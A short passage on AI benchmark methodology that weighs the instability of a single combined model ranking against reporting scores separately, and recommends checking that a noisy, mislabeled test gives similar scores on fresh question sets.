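This conflicts with the wish for one stable ranking, since Zhang and Hardt found that overall rankings are least stable when tasks rank models differently. Reporting the scores separately would avoid the conflict, though developers could then advertise whichever scores suited them. Reviewers would also have to avoid rewarding noise, since a test with many wrong labels is also hard to predict from other tests. They would need to check that a model gets a similar score on a fresh set of questions for the same test.
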